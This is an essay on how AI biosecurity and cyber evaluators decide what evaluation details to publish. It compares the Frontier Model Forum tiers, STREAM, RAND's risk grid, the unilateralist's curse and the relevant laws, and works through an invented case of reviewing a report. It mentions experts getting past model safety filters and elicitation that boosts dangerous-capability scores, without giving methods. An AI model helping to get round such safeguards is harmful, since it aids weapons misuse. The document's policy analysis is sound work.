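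Cyber evaluators should not copy the biological approach completely. Software owners can often switch off a vulnerable feature or disconnect a machine before a patch exists, but only if someone tells them which systems are at risk. They also eventually replace old equipment, so evaluators can set a date for reconsidering a decision to withhold details. Human biology cannot be replaced this way, and a dangerous biological method may remain dangerous for decades.

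### The case against biological secrecy in cyber work

Opponents of a general move towards secrecy can point out that a high score on a cyber test is not a hazard in the way a pathogen is. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that harm also depends on whether attackers use a model's abilities and what they gain from them. For example, language models can write convincing phishing emails, but the FBI recorded no notable rise in phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, so writing the emails was probably not what limited scammers. Researchers have also published thousands of papers on images designed to fool AI vision systems, yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda knew of no documented case of criminals using the main technique to cause harm.

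Their evidence predates Mythos Preview, which can do much more than write emails. It is also a weak reason to publish a working attack on unpatched software, because the attacker's next step is obvious in that case.

Experience with security tools also supports openness. Carlini and colleagues recall similar fears about fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs to make it crash. Attackers did use fuzzers, but so did defenders, who now run them routinely on important open-source projects. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run too, though they think attackers could have the advantage during the transition.

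The strongest practical objection to secrecy is that it removes the pressure to fix flaws, which disclosure deadlines were meant to create. When a security researcher withholds a flaw, the company may postpone the repair, because customers cannot complain about a danger they have not heard of. Withholding a biological method does not usually let a company delay a repair.

Even a publisher with a disclosure deadline can miss it. In November 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it had not disclosed some serious flaws within 90 days of reporting them, as its deadline required, and it gave the developers another 30 days. The extra time may well have been sensible for overworked volunteers, but attackers could have been looking for the same flaws throughout. If evaluators had no deadline, many flaws would probably stay secret because nobody got round to fixing them.

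## How evaluators decide what to leave out

Evaluators of biological risk have to decide what to leave out of a report before publishing it, because they have no agreed date for releasing everything. Researchers who find a software flaw, by comparison, can follow a disclosure deadline. Several groups have written rules to help evaluators decide, and lawmakers have begun to limit what AI developers may withhold.

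### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum published its tiers for sharing biological evaluations on 18 March 2025. The tiers divide readers into the public, trusted networks (such as government agencies, other developers and known researchers), and the few parties responsible for making a model safe. The Forum advises evaluators to share something more widely only when they are highly confident that this won't create an information or attention hazard.

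| Information | Recommended audience | Marked as depending on the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Research question | Public | No |
| Scientific field | Public, with subfields in general terms | No |
| General method, such as a benchmark or a trial | Public | No |
| Methods and results of public benchmarks | Public, in full | No |
| Background of human participants | Public | No |
| Limitations | Public | No |
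| Models tested | Public | Yes |
| Sample tasks | Public, if harmless | Yes |
| How evaluators calculated the results | Public | Yes |
| Main findings, including the overall risk level | Public | Yes |
| Full threat model | Trusted networks | Yes |
| Detailed methods | Trusted networks | No |
| Detailed interpretation of results | Trusted networks | Yes |
| Scaffolds, further training and other enhancements | Trusted networks | Yes |
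| Specific weaknesses in a model | Private | Yes |
| Data used to make a model better at the test | Private | No |
| Private test sets | Private | No |

Evaluators would normally publish a main finding, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that a finding may be too sensitive to publish if it confirms a specific new biological threat. The Forum's footnotes also let evaluators say less about the subfield or the participants if the results are worrying, although the table treats both as fixed.

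When evaluators vary how much detail they publish, readers can learn from what is left out. If an evaluator names the subfield in nine reports but not in the tenth, people will guess that the tenth test had a worrying result and may work out why. Evaluators can reduce this problem by choosing a level of detail before they see any results and keeping to it even when the results are reassuring.

The Forum suggests releasing details of a specific weakness more widely after the developer patches it or after a set period, such as 12 months. A patch removes at least the known danger, while a year's wait helps only if the company has retired the model by then or attackers have lost interest. For an open-weight model, the weakness will be just as usable after 12 months. The Forum suggests no release date for full threat models or detailed methods, so those stay restricted until somebody decides to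 release them.

Evaluators have sometimes disclosed more than the Forum recommends. It recommends telling only trusted networks that an unnamed model can be exploited, but the UK's AI Security Institute publicly reported that an expert had got past one unnamed system's safeguards in 10 minutes. The Forum also recommends keeping the detailed methods of uplift studies within trusted networks or fully private, but Hong and colleagues published theirs at length. Neither decision has led to any known misuse, though such misuse would be hard to detect.

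### Where the STREAM standard asks for more

McCaslin and colleagues designed their STREAM standard to get developers to disclose more information. It covers only question benchmarks and similar automated tests in chemistry and biology. For each criterion, a developer gets half a point for meeting the minimum requirement and a whole point for meeting a fuller one. The score measures only the reporting, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the developer describes it honestly.

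Most of what McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report would be of no use to an attacker. This includes the margin of error, how graders settled disagreements, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion, and whether anyone notable disagreed with that conclusion. None of the Forum's tiers would stop a developer from publishing these facts. The Forum also agrees with McCaslin and colleagues that a report should include a sample question with any dangerous details removed.

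The two sets of rules conflict over how much of the threat model to publish. To earn even half a point under McCaslin and colleagues' rules, a developer must give the type of attacker, the kind of weapon and the AI ability that would help. In their example, a small group has about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree, and laboratory technique is a major barrier. The Forum reserves "fully specified" threat models for trusted networks but doesn't define the phrase. Most reviewers would probably accept the example because it names no particular agent, though a strict one could object that it identifies laboratory technique as a major barrier.

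The conflict over elicitation is sharper. To earn a full point, developers must describe their elicitation methods in great detail, including the data used for any further training and, if possible, sample prompts. The Forum would publish only general principles and the amount of effort spent.

McCaslin and colleagues also want results from different test conditions. In their invented example, a model's score rises from 47.3 percent to 52.6 percent with extra scaffolding, and to 63.7 percent when the model also gets more computing power and the best of its five answers is counted. Honest readers can use these figures to judge how much the result depends on effort, but attackers can also use them to choose which improvements to make. McCaslin and colleagues don't mark this criterion as sensitive, although they allow developers to withhold information if they reasonably believe that revealing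 it would be against the public interest.

A developer can mostly satisfy both sets of rules by using an outside reviewer. STREAM deducts no points for a sensitive omission if an independent body has vouched for it, and the Forum's trusted networks already include bodies that could do this. The Forum's tiers, however, let developers leave out such details without the check that STREAM requires. STREAM's rule is better because, without a check, a developer could use a real hazard as an excuse to hide a weak test.

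### Three principles from biology

The advice Lewis and colleagues gave biologists in 2019 explains much of the reasoning behind these rules. They recommended predicting hazards before work begins, comparing how much the information would help good and bad actors, and disclosing it in the way that most disadvantages bad actors.

Lewis and colleagues doubt that a fixed list of dangerous topics is enough, since work on other topics can also produce hazardous information. They also advise considering future hazards, because a fact may become more dangerous as techniques get cheaper.

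*Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian, 2024) illustrates how publishing something early can increase risk. In its example, one weapon design accounts for 5 percent of the risk of a biological catastrophe over 30 years and would become widely known in 10 years anyway. Publishing it now exposes the world to it for 30 years instead of 20, which increases the risk from that design by half. Bakerlee and Alexanian conclude that this could add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk, but that would be true only if a catastrophe were otherwise certain. The correct figure is 2.5 percent of the existing risk. If the existing risk is 4 percent, early publication adds 0.1 percentage points, or one extra catastrophe in a thousand such cases, which is still a very large risk for one paper to add.

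The 2001 mousepox study, in which a modified virus killed vaccinated mice, shows how hard it is to compare how much publication helps attackers and defenders. The Australian government favoured publication largely because another laboratory might make the same change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. Critics thought information about altering a relative of smallpox could only do harm. Other scientists at the same institution said the result was predictable. If so, both arguments are weaker, because competent people on either side could have worked it out themselves. Some experts later credited the paper with prompting research on smallpox drugs.

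Lewis and colleagues suggested three options between full publication and silence: checking who gets access, leaving a possible misuse unstated so that readers would have to infer it, and relying on technical language that professionals understand. They warned that the last two might stop working as science became more accessible. A chatbot can now explain technical language to anyone, so checking who gets access, as MLCommons does for its full records, looks like the most durable option.

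Bakerlee and Alexanian are comfortable saying that some DNA companies fail to screen orders properly, but would not list the companies. They also accept discussion of how well AI models explain well-known biological weapons, including public methods of measuring this, but think that discussing models' ability to devise new weapons could be hazardous. Evaluators can draw similar lines, although even a general statement may be hazardous if hardly anyone has thought of the idea.

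### Scoring a hazard on a grid

*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure that RAND staff developed to decide whether to publish RAND's own biosecurity work. Researchers fill in a short form, which typically takes less than half an hour, with their proposal. They complete a longer form within eight weeks of starting the project or by its midpoint, whichever comes first, and repeat both forms before publication.

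Eight of the answers on the longer form are scores from 1 to 5. Four concern the likelihood of misuse and four concern its consequences. The researchers average each set and convert the averages into one score for likelihood and one for impact. These two scores pick out a square on a five-by-five grid, and each square belongs to a risk group:

| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restrictions |
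| Intermediate | Publish without the hazardous parts, such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Share the results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

For instance, a study that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for impact is an intermediate risk. RAND's leaders then weigh this result against the researchers' written answers, including those about benefits. They can also ask a review board of internal and outside experts for advice.

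The grid is least reliable for unlikely disasters. Its lowest likelihood score covers both a 0.01 percent chance and a 1 percent chance, so an attack that would kill a million people falls in the same square whether the expected deaths are 100 or 10,000. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend calculating the expected harm directly for very unlikely but severe events, which include most of the serious hazards in biological evaluations.

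The grid also doesn't score benefits, so two studies with the same scores get the same recommendation, even if one would lead companies to repair a safeguard and the other would only interest specialists. Leaders can take that difference into account, but they get no help from the scores.

The grid would probably be more useful if evaluators scored each item in a report separately, so that one dangerous test question doesn't stop them from publishing a harmless margin of error. The scores also help reviewers see what to discuss when they disagree, for example when one gives an item a 2 for likelihood and another gives it a 4.

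### When any one person can publish

Careful rules achieve little if someone else has the same information and ignores them. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) calculated the strength of the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for well-meaning people to publish too much when each can act alone. Suppose N people know something that would do more harm than good if published, and each independently has a chance p of wrongly thinking that publication would be good. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

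In one example from the model, each person who has the information has about a 16 percent chance of mistakenly publishing it. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 50 percent with four people and 82 percent with ten. The risk rises even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone.

Official refusals don't always stop such a person. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish describe how New Zealand's government refused to approve the release of a rabbit disease for pest control. The disease began to spread anyway in 1997, and the authorities believe farmers smuggled it in.

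The unilateralist's curse also applies when any one reviewer can block publication. Suppose a report would do more good than harm, but each of four reviewers has a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking otherwise. The chance that at least one of them blocks it is again about 50 percent. An organisation that gives every reviewer a veto will therefore publish too little.

A majority vote reduces the risk of both publishing a harmful report and withholding a safe one. If five people vote and each has an independent 16 percent chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only about 3 percent of the time. If any one of the five could publish alone, a harmful report would be published 58 percent of the time. In practice, the advantage of voting is smaller, because reviewers with the same employer or training tend to make the same mistakes.

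People who can't consult one another can still demand stronger evidence before they publish. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that in a simple case with four people, each should publish only if the apparent benefit is at least as large as the typical error in such estimates. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people who allow for the views of silent colleagues can largely avoid the unilateralist's curse, and criticises the common belief that it affects everyone.

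Others doubt that the curse is a problem at all. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede it is not clear that following the group would have made history go better. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US study of the Vietnam War, although most people with access presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. In AI evaluation, the critics' argument is persuasive for disclosing conclusions against the group's wishes, but weak for disclosing methods. An employee who reveals that a company hid a failed safety test can inform the public without publishing anything an attacker could use.

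Outside review helps with the unilateralist's curse by turning one person's decision into a group's, but only if the author accepts the group's decision. An author who asks five reviewers in turn until one approves has a 58 percent chance of getting a harmful report through, the same as if any of the five could publish it alone. Evaluators should therefore choose their reviewers before seeing the results and keep a record of any refusals. RAND's board can only advise, and Atanda and colleagues admit that self-regulation sometimes fails.

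Reviewers can also notice hazards that authors overlook. Crawford and colleagues recount how, in 1972, a student told people outside her laboratory about its plans for a virus experiment. Her supervisor then received a warning about dangers the laboratory had not fully considered. But Crawford and colleagues point out that reviewers may be unable to explain an objection without repeating the hazardous information, which makes it hard for the author to challenge a bad decision.

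Reviewers can't stop researchers elsewhere from publishing the same discovery. Shared rules such as the Forum's tiers offer some protection, since several companies can follow them without discussing each case, but they don't restrain companies outside the Forum.

### What the law lets developers omit

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train the largest AI models, and most of its reporting duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. When such a company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. It can publish these summaries in a system card.

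The required summaries already leave out a lot, and the company may remove more when necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the removal, and must keep the full version for five years. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

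These rules allow every omission in the Forum's tiers that protects public safety. They also allow companies to withhold trade secrets, even when publishing them wouldn't help anyone misuse AI. The provision on redactions is less strict than STREAM because it doesn't require an outside reviewer to confirm that a cut was necessary. It would help if companies had to say which of the permitted reasons applies to each cut, so that readers could tell safety redactions from commercial ones.

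The law also includes a version of the argument that a model adds nothing new. It defines a catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It excludes risks from information in a model's answers if people can find substantially the same information in a public source other than an AI model. This test applies to models and doesn't cover whether an evaluation report is safe to publish.

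The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission says the chapter on safety and security concerns only the small number of companies with the most advanced models. The chapter on transparency is open to all providers, and companies that sign up must give their model documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. Public release is only recommended, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, so a company can follow the transparency chapter without publishing any of this documentation.

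### Reviewing an invented report

Suppose an evaluator has tested whether Orchid, an imaginary hosted model, would help with biological weapons. Two experienced reviewers, Mara and Jonas, read the draft before publication and quickly agree on half of it.

| Item in the draft | Publish | Withhold or share privately | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attackers are novices with a small laboratory | Their skill and budget | The agent and the route | Yes |
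| Orchid scored 58% on 200 private questions, and specialists scored 31% | Scores and margins of error | The questions | Yes |
| A sample question | One harmless, typical question | Any with hazardous details | Yes |
| A trial with 60 novices found no significant benefit | Group sizes, results and limitations | The scoring guide | Yes |
| Orchid's advice usually went wrong at one step | That some advice was wrong | The correct advice | Not about naming the step |
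| An unfamiliar technique raised the score by 16 points | Hours and budget | The full recipe | Not about naming the type of technique |
| Fern, an open-weight model, scored 55% and rarely refused | The range of scores | The tasks Fern did best | Not about naming Fern |
| Experts got past Orchid's filter in nine hours | The time, after a fix | The exact method | Not about when to publish more |

Mara wants to name the step where Orchid's advice went wrong, so that other evaluators can test it in later models. She thinks an attacker would soon discover the problem himself, but Jonas thinks a novice might never notice it. They estimate the added harm as N × u × Δp × L, and agree on five groups (N), a one-in-five chance that each reads the report (u), and 10,000 deaths from a successful attack (L). Jonas thinks the information would raise a reader's chance of success (Δp) by 0.2 percentage points,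 which gives 20 expected deaths. Mara's estimate of the increase is a hundredth of his, so she gets 0.2 expected deaths.

They disagree about only one number, and the evaluator has some evidence on it in the records of the novice trial, which show whether participants realised that the advice was wrong. If most noticed within a day, Mara is probably right, but if they carried on for weeks, Jonas has the better case. Lewis and colleagues advise treating uncertainty as a reason for caution, which favours leaving the step out until somebody checks the records.

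Mara and Jonas's argument about the technique repeats the conflict between STREAM and the Forum's tiers. Mara says readers can't tell whether 58 percent is close to Orchid's limit unless they know roughly what the evaluator did. Jonas replies that the technique's name alone could save an attacker months of searching, since few people have thought of this approach. Both would accept a statement from a government institute that it had examined the method and found the test thorough. Mara would accept it reluctantly, because university researchers still wouldn't be able to improve on the technique.

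The Forum's guidance supports both reviewers on Fern. It favours naming a model that is already public, so that outside security experts can respond. It also says that evaluators should not disclose that a particular model has an exploitable weakness if this could significantly increase biological risk. Fern fits both descriptions. Mara would warn the companies that host Fern, give them a month to add filters, and then name it. Jonas points out that filters won't affect the copies people have already downloaded. Whether to name Fern depends partly on how many attackers could run it themselves. Neither reviewer knows this, so they put the question to a vote of five reviewers the evaluator chose before testing began.

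Orchid's developer blocks the route through the filter within two weeks. Mara would then publish the nine-hour figure and the general type of weakness. Jonas would publish the figure but keep the type of weakness private for 12 months, in case a related route still works. They agree that the evaluator will release the type of weakness once its experts have spent another nine hours on related routes without getting through.
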